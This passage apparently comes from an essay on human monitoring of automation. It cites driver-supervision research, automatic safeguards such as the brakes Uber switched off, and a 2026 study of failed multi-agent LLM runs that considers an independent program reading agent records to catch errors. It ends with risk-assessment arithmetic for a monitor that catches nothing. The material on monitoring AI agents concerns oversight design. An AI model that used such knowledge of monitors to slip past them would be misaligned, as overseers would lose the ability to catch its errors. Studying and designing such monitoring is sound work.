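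Researchers seldom recommend removing the monitoring role. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the recommendations of influential automation studies into six groups. Fewer than about 5% of the studies suggested avoiding the role, and about half suggested reducing it, for instance by using automation less of the time. Around 70% or more suggested supporting the person's thinking or making better use of the surroundings. These figures don't show that avoiding the role works less well, because a survey of ways to keep supervisors engaged was bound to find few studies that recommended avoiding the role.

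Another possibility is an automatic safeguard, like the brakes that Uber switched off. In the example, it would have to stop 75% of the faults that people miss. A test on all faults could be misleading, because the faults that people miss may also be the hardest for a machine to detect.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that a safeguard, such as an independent program that reads the record, could have detected many of the errors. But an AI model did the analysis, knowing that each run had failed, and nobody tested how many errors such a program would catch or how many sound runs it would stop.

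If neither restriction nor a safeguard is enough, the organisation's risk assessment should assume that the monitor catches nothing. The automation would then need to have no more than one serious fault in 10,000 hours without the monitor's help, or stay switched off. The organisation could still keep someone on duty, because a person who catches 60% of faults prevents a good deal of harm and the law may require human oversight.
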